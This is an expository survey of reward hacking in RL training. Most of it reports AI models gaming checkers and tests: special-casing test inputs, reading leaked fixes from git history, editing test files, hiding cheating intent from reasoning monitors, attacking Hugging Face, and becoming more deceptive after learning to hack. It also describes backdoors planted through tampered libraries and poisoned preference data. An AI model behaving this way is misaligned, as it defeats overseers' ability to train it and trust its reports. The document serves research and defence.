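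Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If eight explanations all earn 1, the group average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0. Each advantage is then (1 − 1) / (0 + ε) = 0, whether the explanation is precise or padded, and the model does not change. This happened in 137 of the 150 steps. If one explanation had used the wrong word, it would have received an advantage of about −2.65 and the others about +0.38, but the model would have learned only about that word.

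### Predicting the damage from selection error

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each checker's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. They counted a tie as half an error.

For example, suppose explanation A cites exactly the right three features, B cites eight including those three, and C cites only one of the three. Their F1 scores are 1, 0.55 and 0.5. The sufficiency checker ties A and B and ranks both above C. A tie counts as half an error, so its selection error over the three pairs is 0.17. The outcome-only checker ties all three pairs, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as ranking at random. A checker that overrates every explanation by the same amount has a selection error of 0 and does no harm, because training compares outputs within a group.

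| Checker | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training (from 0.731) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores superfluous features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores all cited features | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
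| Outdated | Lacks one access rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Sometimes misreads an explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Two values in the last column are from separate runs. The judge's selection error comes from a different set of cases from the others.

Selection error alone does not give the right order, since the outcome-only checker ranks worst but did less harm than the sufficiency checker. It rarely changed the policy at all. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of training steps that carried a signal:

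true reward lost ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

The constant β is 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. In the first sufficiency run, 82 of 150 steps carried a signal, so the estimated loss relative to exact training is 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55, or 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20. For the outcome-only checker, the estimated loss is 0.08 and the actual loss was 0.16.

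They fitted this formula after the original runs, and its constants did not fit later ones. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency checker did harm every time, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. Selection error is therefore a good warning that a policy will lose reward, but it does not reliably predict how much. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the result for the language-model judge comes from a single run.

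### Lists in place of rules

The sufficiency checker is exact but tests the wrong property. The checker in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) had the same flaw. Models read descriptions of toy trains and had to state a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But the checker only tested whether an answer gave each train the right label, so "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" also passed.

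To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other attributes, and checked the same answer again. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing. When train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works, but the list still uses the old name, which no longer matches any train.

GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All models together produced 40 on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. Some answers disguised the list as a rule in which a train is eastbound if it has any of several named cars.

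Models not trained with RLVR, such as GPT-4o, produced no lists. But they differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap between the original and renamed scores opened midway through training and kept widening, but it stayed near zero when the renamed check was the reward.

Renaming removes the incentive for this trick but leaves attributes unchanged, so an answer that listed a full description of every eastbound train would still pass. Testing the answer on new trains would catch many such lists.

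### Attacking a checker before training

A developer can also search for a checker's flaws before a policy exploits them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) did this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic, code and tool calls, along with a strict version of each, and looked for wrong answers that only the faulty version accepted.

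The faulty arithmetic checker took the first number it found as the answer. For 7 × 8, it would accept a response that began "56 is a common guess" and ended "Final answer: 54". It accepted 83 per cent of the wrong answers in the test. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23 per cent, a check for contradictions made no further difference, and tighter number matching reduced it to zero. For code, the rate fell from 55 to 26 per cent when the checker stopped treating printed text as a result, and to zero with hidden tests.

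A simple search that received only the faulty checker's rewards found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, and within four attempts in all 100. Another search ended with arithmetic answers that earned an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15 per cent of them.

These searches chose from a fixed set of answer templates, and Ray trained no language model. The zeros apply only to the kinds of wrong answer that the fuzzer generated. Fuzzing still takes so little compute that developers can run it before every training run, and each exploit it finds points to a missing check.

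### Rubrics and language-model judges

Policies exploit rubric judges more gradually. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three stronger models reviewed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited every 25 steps. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, all three reviewers rejected 39 per cent of these criteria at the first review and 65 per cent at the last. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

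Before training, only about 10 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria were false positives. The most common mistake, about a third of the total for both judges, was to give credit when an answer met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes overall as the stronger one.

A better judge cannot make up for a gap in the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, even with the stronger judge in training, models grading without a rubric preferred the original policy's answers on 78 per cent of prompts, while models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy's. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The graders without a rubric have biases too, but a difference in taste does not easily explain a loss of factual accuracy.

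*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus random noise, and hacking as growth in the average bias during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies in that study exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

Other judges failed more severely. *Checking the Checkers* reviews one experiment in which the judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

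*Rubric Dropout* (2026) spots such problems by having the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. A constant bias in either judge shifts its scores by the same amount throughout training, so only a widening gap between the two judges' scores counts as evidence of hacking. The method misses weaknesses that both judges share. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies that were trained against reasoning models and learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge.

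### A leaky test suite that did little harm

In a preregistered trial, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python tasks. One version earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a different set of about 105 tests per task. Both received the same amount of training.

After 400 steps, the version trained on the larger set was only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful loss. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, so the proxy reward was inflated, but the policy did not get noticeably worse.

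Part of the explanation is that many of the apparent errors were not real. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48 per cent were definitely wrong. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty test or a time limit.

The policy also had little to learn from the definitely wrong programs. Suppose that, of eight programs, three are right, three are wrong but pass the tests, and two fail. The average reward is 0.75, so each of the six programs that pass scores 0.25 above it. Training makes all six more likely without favouring the wrong ones. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

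There was also no general trick to discover. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes. By contrast, padding an explanation raises the sufficiency score on every problem, so each success reinforces the same behavior.

The trial therefore does not contradict the other experiments, but it also doesn't show that leaky tests are harmless in general, because the models were small and the training was short. An exploratory analysis also suggested that the policy improved less on new tasks when trained with leaky tests, although the effect came mostly from a few tasks and did not replicate cleanly in the other two model families.

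### Whether the policy can reach the error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted different errors in an exact arithmetic checker. With the exact checker, a model reached about 86 per cent accuracy. When any answer that contained "Certainly" also earned the reward, accuracy stalled at 64 per cent. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

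The model could put the trigger "Certainly!" in front of a normal calculation, but the trigger "python" led it to write code and make up the output. Egashira and colleagues describe this difference by the average true advantage of answers that contain the trigger. Suppose that half of all answers are right, but only a tenth of those that mention "python" are. In one large group, the average true advantage of the "python" answers is (0.1 − 0.5) / 0.5, or −0.8. Frequent triggers with a negative value led to collapse, and frequent triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

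Error rates did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one led to a plateau. Accepting near misses on only one side halved the range of accepted errors but made the final result worse. False negatives were less harmful, even when the checker rejected every correct answer in English, a case in which one model learned to answer in Chinese.

*Checking the Checkers* also concludes from 58 studies that the harm depends more on whether the policy can find and repeat an error than on how often the error occurs. The harm also depends on how easily the policy can succeed honestly. Policies that could alter the checker returned to hacking most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. The lists in Helff and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since they were most common on the hardest problems. But a policy needs some ability to exploit a flaw.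 In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' replications, the sufficiency checker did almost no harm to a weak model until the model had received more preparation, after which the harm was clear.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when the problem reinforces itself. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the duplicate-removal example, q rose from 0.2 (15 of 75) to 1 as the empty-list program displaced the correct programs.

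They prove that, in an idealised version of training, q grows exactly when

(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The vectors g, h and n are the parameter changes that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. Padding plausibly works this way, because a model that learns to cite more features will find more of the right ones and add more superfluous ones. With the leaky tests, learning to program better may instead have tended to reduce the errors. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacking that is already common tends to spread.

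Moya and colleagues also prove that analyzing the training record alone cannot reveal the errors. The record contains only outputs and the checker's verdicts, and it would look identical if every accepted output were correct. Someone has to add outside knowledge by checking some of the accepted outputs.

The researchers tested this on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits, with a checker that tested only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of outputs, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted outputs and used the results to correct the training, 95.2 per cent were correct.

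Egashira and colleagues also found that occasional use of an exact checker helped. Using it on one training step in ten was enough to overcome a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Flaws in code and flaws in judges

Policies learn to exploit flaws in code and in learned judges in much the same way. The clearest difference is how an overseer can repair those flaws.

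A code checker gives the same output the same verdict each time, so a wrong output that passes once will always pass. Random errors are less dangerous because they favour no particular behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model that scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent without the reversals. But learned judges can also make systematic errors. A trained reward model is a fixed function too, and the judge that rewarded "Thought Process:" did so consistently enough for the policy to exploit it. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, the language-model judge did no measurable harm, while two deterministic checkers left the policy worse than before training.

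Repairs to code are more precise and dependable than repairs to judges. Once a checker requires a marked final answer, an unmarked one cannot pass, however the policy phrases it. Fine-tuning a judge to reject known tricks cut its average number of false positives in training from 655 to 42, according to *Checking the Checkers*, but a new search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted between 9 and 31 per cent of the time. Code has this advantage only for flaws that someone has identified. If a rubric omits factual accuracy or a checker never tests for a general rule, the overseer must notice the omission before repairing it.

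Code also makes some flaws visible before training. A programmer who reads the sufficiency formula can see that it does not penalise superfluous features, but nobody can find such a flaw by reading a reward model's weights. An overseer can measure the selection error of either the formula or the reward model by using examples whose true quality is known.

Once training has begun, the reward curve doesn't reveal either kind of flaw, and the outputs may look respectable. The wrong programs in Zhang's trial resembled honest attempts. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest F1 score, because citing nearly every feature reduced precision only slightly on those rules. The padding was visible only in the separate figures for precision and recall.

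## Audits and field reports: reward programs in use

In Zhang's trial, leaky tests did little harm, but the tasks were short Python exercises. Coding agents also train on much larger tasks, which developers usually build from the public history of software projects. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known set of 500 such tasks.

Each task gives the agent a bug report and a snapshot of the project from just before its developers fixed the bug. The agent edits the code, which is then checked with two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second already passes and should keep passing. The developers' own fix, called the gold patch, passes both groups. The developers wrote the tests to check that fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that is correct or accept one that is incorrect.

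### Attacking the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often such tests accept a wrong patch. The audit, which first appeared in June, covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects. For each task, a language model received the bug report, the tests the fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

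A passing patch may have fixed the bug, so Rajan compared each one with the gold patch. If their text differed, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both patches. A task counts as hackable if a passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch on at least one input.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 of the 49 tasks had a passing patch. On three, the only passing patches were the gold patch or a trivial rewording of it. The other 11, or 22.4 per cent of the 49, were hackable. One exploit enabled security settings only for the file names that appear in the test. Another checked which function was calling it and behaved differently inside two particular tests.

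The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt, found exploits for 57.8 per cent of the tasks, averaged over three runs. The tests had not changed, so the whole increase came from the attacker. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. No single run of Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for more than 29 tasks, but the three runs together found them for 35. Tests that reject three patches from one model may still accept a fourth, or one from a better model.

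The rate also depends on what information the attacker has. Without the excerpt from the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0 per cent, and 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the gold patch. Fixing the bug was often the easiest way to pass, although the model may also have memorized the published fix. A policy in training doesn't normally see the gold patch either, and nobody tells it to cheat. But it makes many more attempts, and training reinforces whatever passes.

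A patch can also behave differently from the gold patch and still be valid, because bug reports leave some details open. The rates were 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 when only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report were counted.

### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan then checked patches that no attacker had written. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 records of agent runs used to fine-tune a coding model. The project kept a run only if its patch passed the tests, so the tests served as a reward. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the correct fix, leaving out any whose text matched it. Of the 873, 169 (19.4 per cent) gave a different result from the correct fix on a case that the bug report describes. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 of them (6.9 per cent of the 873) to be wrong fixes. It judged most of the others harmless,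 for example because only the order or formatting of the output differed.

One of the wrong fixes recognised the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Another dropped the encryption and signature checks from a login service. The same method found wrong fixes in 5.4 per cent of 485 patches in R2E-Gym, a second public training set, and in 2.3 per cent of 384 in a third set, from Nvidia.

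These rates are much lower than the attack rates, probably because most of the agents were trying to solve the task. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, shows the same gap. A single round of attacks found exploits for 9 of its 112 tasks, but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models were found to be wrong on review.

Language models made all of these judgements about wrong fixes, and no person labelled any of the cases. A second model reviewed the 169 SWE-smith patches. It agreed with the first review on 56 of the 60 patches judged wrong and called 32 others wrong. The share of wrong fixes is 6.4 per cent counting only patches that both reviews called wrong, and 10.5 per cent counting those that either did. The same family of models wrote the comparison scripts and did the reviews, so a weakness common to the family could go unnoticed.

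### Tests that reject correct work

Other audits have found many tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

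The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description reports a single bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

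OpenAI picked these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so 59.4 per cent overstates the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16 per cent of the 500.

Tests can reward a model for what it remembers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

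OpenAI at first recommended a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers identified 249 in a separate review. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. Audits that rely on models alone may therefore miss some false positives.

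### Repairing the tests

A language model can write extra tests to block an exploit, but Rajan found that 61.9 per cent of such tests failed on the gold patch. Some had a wrong import path, and some asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding these tests would have made the suite reject correct work.

Rajan also used a language model to judge whether each new test would block the exploit it targeted. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the tests, only 31 were right. In one experiment the model rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The June version of the audit had relied on such judgements and reported repairs to nine of 11 tasks.

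Repairs are much more reliable when someone runs every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong one. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data and, for 290 of them, produced tests that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails. Each test is known to block only one wrong fix, and others may remain. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker still found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version, including a table of the 16 queries that the tests used.

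### Answers left in the environment

Even a perfect test suite can reward an agent for copying the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually build a task by copying a project's whole public repository and resetting it to an earlier date. If they don't clean the copy properly, the later fix stays in the version history, where the agent can find it.

Several developers have caught agents looking up the answer. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on a Django bug displayed the fix from the repository's history and then made the same change. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 environments showed the model some form of the reference answer, most often in feedback, tool output or error messages. After its developers removed the history from one group of tasks, an audit found that the model had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions.

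*LEGO-RL* (2026) gives the incidence of four such problems before its developers added defences:

| Problem | Incidence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the version history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one commit while the agent works |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| Agent downloads the correct fix | 1.9% | Restrict network access |
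| Grader applies the correct fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the task |

In the last case the reward no longer depends on what the agent did, so an agent could earn it without solving the task.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, describes cleaning in more detail. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent compares its patches with the task description. A passing patch that looks wrong suggests a false positive, and a failing patch that looks right suggests a false negative. Another agent then searches the environments for ways to cheat. Xiaomi repeated the search and cleaning until this agent found no more exploits.

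Some cheating still occurred during training. When a grading model confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer, Xiaomi set the reward for that attempt to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a share just under 2 per cent would still mean several hundred cases per step. The figure also excludes any cheating that the audits missed.

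Even patches that passed the tests without cheating could be poor code. Xiaomi's policies increasingly hid errors and loosened validation to pass the tests when no grader ranked the passing patches by quality. They tended to write smaller, more maintainable patches when the grader was used.

Some environments are broken. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, ran all 14,601 environments in a public collection called TMax and found 6.9 per cent invalid. Most of these failed a check of their starting state, before any agent had acted. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, excluded SWE-bench Pro tasks with reported faults, which left 618 of the original 731. A developer who sees every attempt at a faulty task fail may think the task is just hard.

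### Exploited tests in production training

In March 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its models' reasoning during training. In one, a model plans to "circumvent verify to always return true". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the excerpts and reports that when OpenAI used a monitor of the reasoning as part of the reward, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

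Outside evaluators soon found similar behaviour in finished models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on a large set of software tasks, and in every run of one AI research task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common across the set of research tasks as on the software tasks, perhaps because the model could read the entire scoring program. On a task that asked for a fast program, o3 searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer and returned it.

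METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when told not to reward hack, nearly as many as the 16 of 20 without that instruction. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) found that a general warning made most newer models use planted answers less often but did not end the practice. These were tests, so the models earned no reward for cheating, and the results are only indirect evidence of what training had taught them.

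More recent incidents have gone beyond altering tests. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months in 2026 while their training continued. In July they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on code may also start to behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations, but Rogero notes that it persisted in more complex tasks.

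Inoculation prompting worked better. The developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so hacking becomes a case of following instructions. Researchers do not fully understand why this limits the spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour, and later work has found gaps in the protection. Anthropic recommends it as one defence among several.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced both results. Misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well as those that had never hacked. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief but still became misaligned.

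Inoculation leaves the flaw in the reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly every time during training, when the prompt contained an inoculating instruction, and almost never after the instruction was removed. A model that exploits the loophole that often gets little practice at the real task, so the developer still has to fix the checker.

### Why ratings have no comparable count

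None of these reports includes a matched group of models trained on ratings of the same work, so they don't show whether raters would have rewarded fewer wrong patches. The closest evidence comes from METR (2026), which had project maintainers review patches that passed the SWE-bench tests and found that they would not have merged many of them. People can therefore catch problems that tests miss, but nobody trained a policy on the maintainers' verdicts, and a policy trained that way might have learned to exploit them too.

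Learned rewards also fail in production. OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The policy learned to mention them, and its answers became training data for later models, which learned to do the same. OpenAI explained the problem in April 2026, after several versions of ChatGPT had shown it.

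An auditor can count the flaws in code cheaply. Rajan's checks on the SWE-bench tasks cost less than 15 dollars in model fees, and anyone can run a disputed patch again. A preference label has no gold patch to compare it with, so checking one requires another person's judgement, and people often disagree about which answer is better. One would therefore expect more published flaws in code than in preference data even if the two were equally unreliable.

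Developers also choose what to disclose. Many of the figures on leaked answers come from reports on a new model or training method, which often also describe the defences that fixed the problem. A developer that searches harder will find more exploits, so a high reported rate may reflect careful auditing, and a developer that reports no exploits may not have looked for them.

### Repairing environments during training

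In 2025 METR suggested that developers respond to a detected exploit by fixing the scoring program instead of punishing the model. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, tested this at Tencent. When an attempt passes the tests but triggers a detector, it keeps its reward, so the policy has no immediate reason to disguise what it did. A second model then proposes a repair to the environment, which takes effect only if it passes three checks:

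- the task description and the existing tests are intact
- the exploit now fails
- the correct solution, or an earlier honest one, still passes.

The last two checks protect the policy from false alarms. Suppose the detector flags a correct program because it runs slowly. A repair would have to make that program fail while another correct program passes. If the tests give all correct programs the same result, no repair can do both, so the environment stays unchanged. This happened with all 448 false alarms that Lu and colleagues examined.

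They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 tasks with eight kinds of planted flaw and tested it on 120 new tasks. The last column gives the share of new tasks that the model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts. Before training, that share was 24.2 per cent.

| Response to exploits | Attempts that cheated in training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise when a monitor objects to the reasoning or code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
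| Penalise when the execution detector objects | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Exclude flagged attempts from training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair environments before training | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair environments during training | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The monitor failed because the policy learned to describe its cheating in harmless terms, such as "cache preheating" for loading the stored answers. The execution detector was unaffected by these descriptions, but penalties based on it also applied to correct programs that ran slowly.

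Most of the improvement came from having a good detector or removing the flaws early. The five-point advantage of repairing flaws during training rather than beforehand is uncertain because there were only 120 test tasks. The researchers had planted the flaws, which made them easier to find than many real ones. The model had also seen 3,000 examples of cheating before the experiment began.

Lu and colleagues also started repairs partway through training, after the policy had learned to cheat. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3 per cent to zero within two steps, but on new, unrepaired tasks the policy still cheated in 85.7 per cent of attempts.

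## Security studies: running specifications that cannot be trusted

Lu and colleagues repaired environments they had prepared themselves. Other developers run environments and grading code that strangers wrote, or train models for customers who supply their own. A stranger's rating is only data and can at worst teach the policy the wrong thing, but a stranger's reward code has to be run, so it can also read files, use the network or fill a disk.

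### Code that harms the machine

Suppose the programmer with the duplicate-removal request downloads a test suite from a stranger. The tests score every program correctly, but one of them also collects the passwords stored on the machine and sends them to its author. Comparing the scores with known answers would not reveal the theft, because the scores are correct.

Public collections make such downloads easy. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) announced a shared collection of training environments that anyone can add to. More than 30 researchers and companies had added environments during a private test. According to Prime Intellect, the hub is also a registry for Python packages, and each environment can list other packages it needs. Installing one environment may therefore install code from several authors.

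Attackers already exploit ordinary package registries. Techzine describes a tampered version of the Python package elementary-data that searched for cloud keys and other credentials. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) mentions torchtriton, a malicious package that some installers fetched in place of the genuine one. An environment hub that distributes packages has the same weakness, although neither case involved one.

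Tampered code can also damage the policy. Vyas and colleagues altered a library component that stores an agent's experience during training. Agents trained with it on Atari games acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. Retraining did not help while the altered component was in use. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor without changing or even observing the rewards, so an overseer who inspects only the reward code may miss the attack.

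The usual protection is a sandbox, which runs a program with limited access to files, the network and the machine's resources. Prime Intellect released a test version of its sandboxes along with the hub. Meta and Hugging Face launched a similar collection, the OpenEnv Hub, in October 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes the goal as sandboxed environments that contain only what a task requires, but the isolation rules were still a draft at launch.

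Services that run customers' grading code set more definite limits. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the grading tools in its fine-tuning service, lists a maximum size of 256 kilobytes for Python code. The code gets no network access, two minutes of running time, 2 gigabytes of memory, 1 gigabyte of disk space and two processor cores. Microsoft sets the same limits for its own service, except that it allows only one core. The network ban would stop the password thief from sending anything out, and the time limit would end an infinite loop. The published limits describe the sandbox's design but don't measure how well it withstands attack. OpenAI is phasing out its graders.

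Open-source training code uses sandboxes less consistently. Zhang, Lu and colleagues observed in *The Missing Half* (February 2026) that several public repositories for reinforcement learning on code use no sandbox. Some sandboxes, such as SandboxFusion, allow access to the network and local files by default. The paper does not count or name the repositories, so it does not show how common it is to train without a sandbox.

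### Reward functions that teach harm

A sandbox does not stop code from returning scores that reward harmful behaviour. Some companies train models for customers who supply the prompts and the reward function. The company's computers generate the answers and update the model, while the customer's computer sends back the scores.

*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a customer of a commercial training service rewards harmful answers. The study used a service called Tinker to train GPT-OSS-20B, a model that normally refuses harmful requests. Another language model scored the harmfulness of its answers on three safety benchmarks, and the average scores rose from 5.3 to 53.0, from 0.2 to 67.7 and from 0.3 to 79.2. The trained model also helped with a type of cyberattack that did not appear in the training data. The paper estimates that training a model this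 way can cost as little as 20 dollars.

The company cannot see the customer's reward function, but it can test it on answers whose quality it already knows. Huang and colleagues propose replacing some of the policy's answers with plainly harmful ones from another model, which serve as bait. The company then calculates

δ = average reward of the bait − average reward of the policy's own answers

If δ is zero or more, the company reverses the sign of every reward in the group. Suppose it sends 24 answers, six of them bait. A harmful reward function might give the bait an average of 8 and the policy's answers an average of 1, so δ is 7. After the reversal, training makes the most harmful of the policy's answers less likely. A reward function for a number puzzle might give the bait an average of 0 and the policy's answers an average of 0.6, so δ is −0.6 and the rewards stay as they are.

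Early in training, the policy may solve no puzzles. Every reward is then 0, so δ is also 0 and the method raises a false alarm. The false alarm is harmless because reversing a group of zeros changes nothing.

Huang and colleagues could not install the defence on Tinker, so they measured it on their own system with smaller models. With the defence, a 3-billion-parameter model had harmfulness scores of 6.8, 1.3 and 8.6 on the three benchmarks, compared with 28.6, 14.7 and 31.9 without it. The defended model's scores were close to their level before training, and it still learned the puzzle. Protection was less complete when the legitimate task was online shopping, where the score on the first benchmark was 22.0 with the defence and 61.1 without it, and results varied widely between runs.

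They also simulated a customer who knew about the bait and tried to disguise the reward function. The share of harmful groups that escaped detection rose from about 5 to 30 per cent. When six of the 24 answers were bait, the final model was no more harmful, because the disguise also spoiled the harmful training signal. With only one bait answer, the harmfulness score rose from 6.1 to 13.7. They tried no other evasion. The defence also depends on the bait resembling the harm that the customer rewards, so openly harmful bait might not expose a reward for subtly insecure code.

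A rubric can have a similar effect without containing code. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) presents edited rubrics that shift a judge's preferences on a chosen kind of task. One contains sensible-looking instructions to mark down unrequested information and not to favour an answer for its length. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the judge still does well on benchmark checks, and the bias passes to policies trained on its choices. A random search also found a rubric with a strong effect, so an overseer could cause such a shift by accident.

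Preference data are vulnerable too. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. The effect was weaker in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), where 10 per cent of the pairs were poisoned but the preference that models learned from them carried over only partly to their answers on new prompts.

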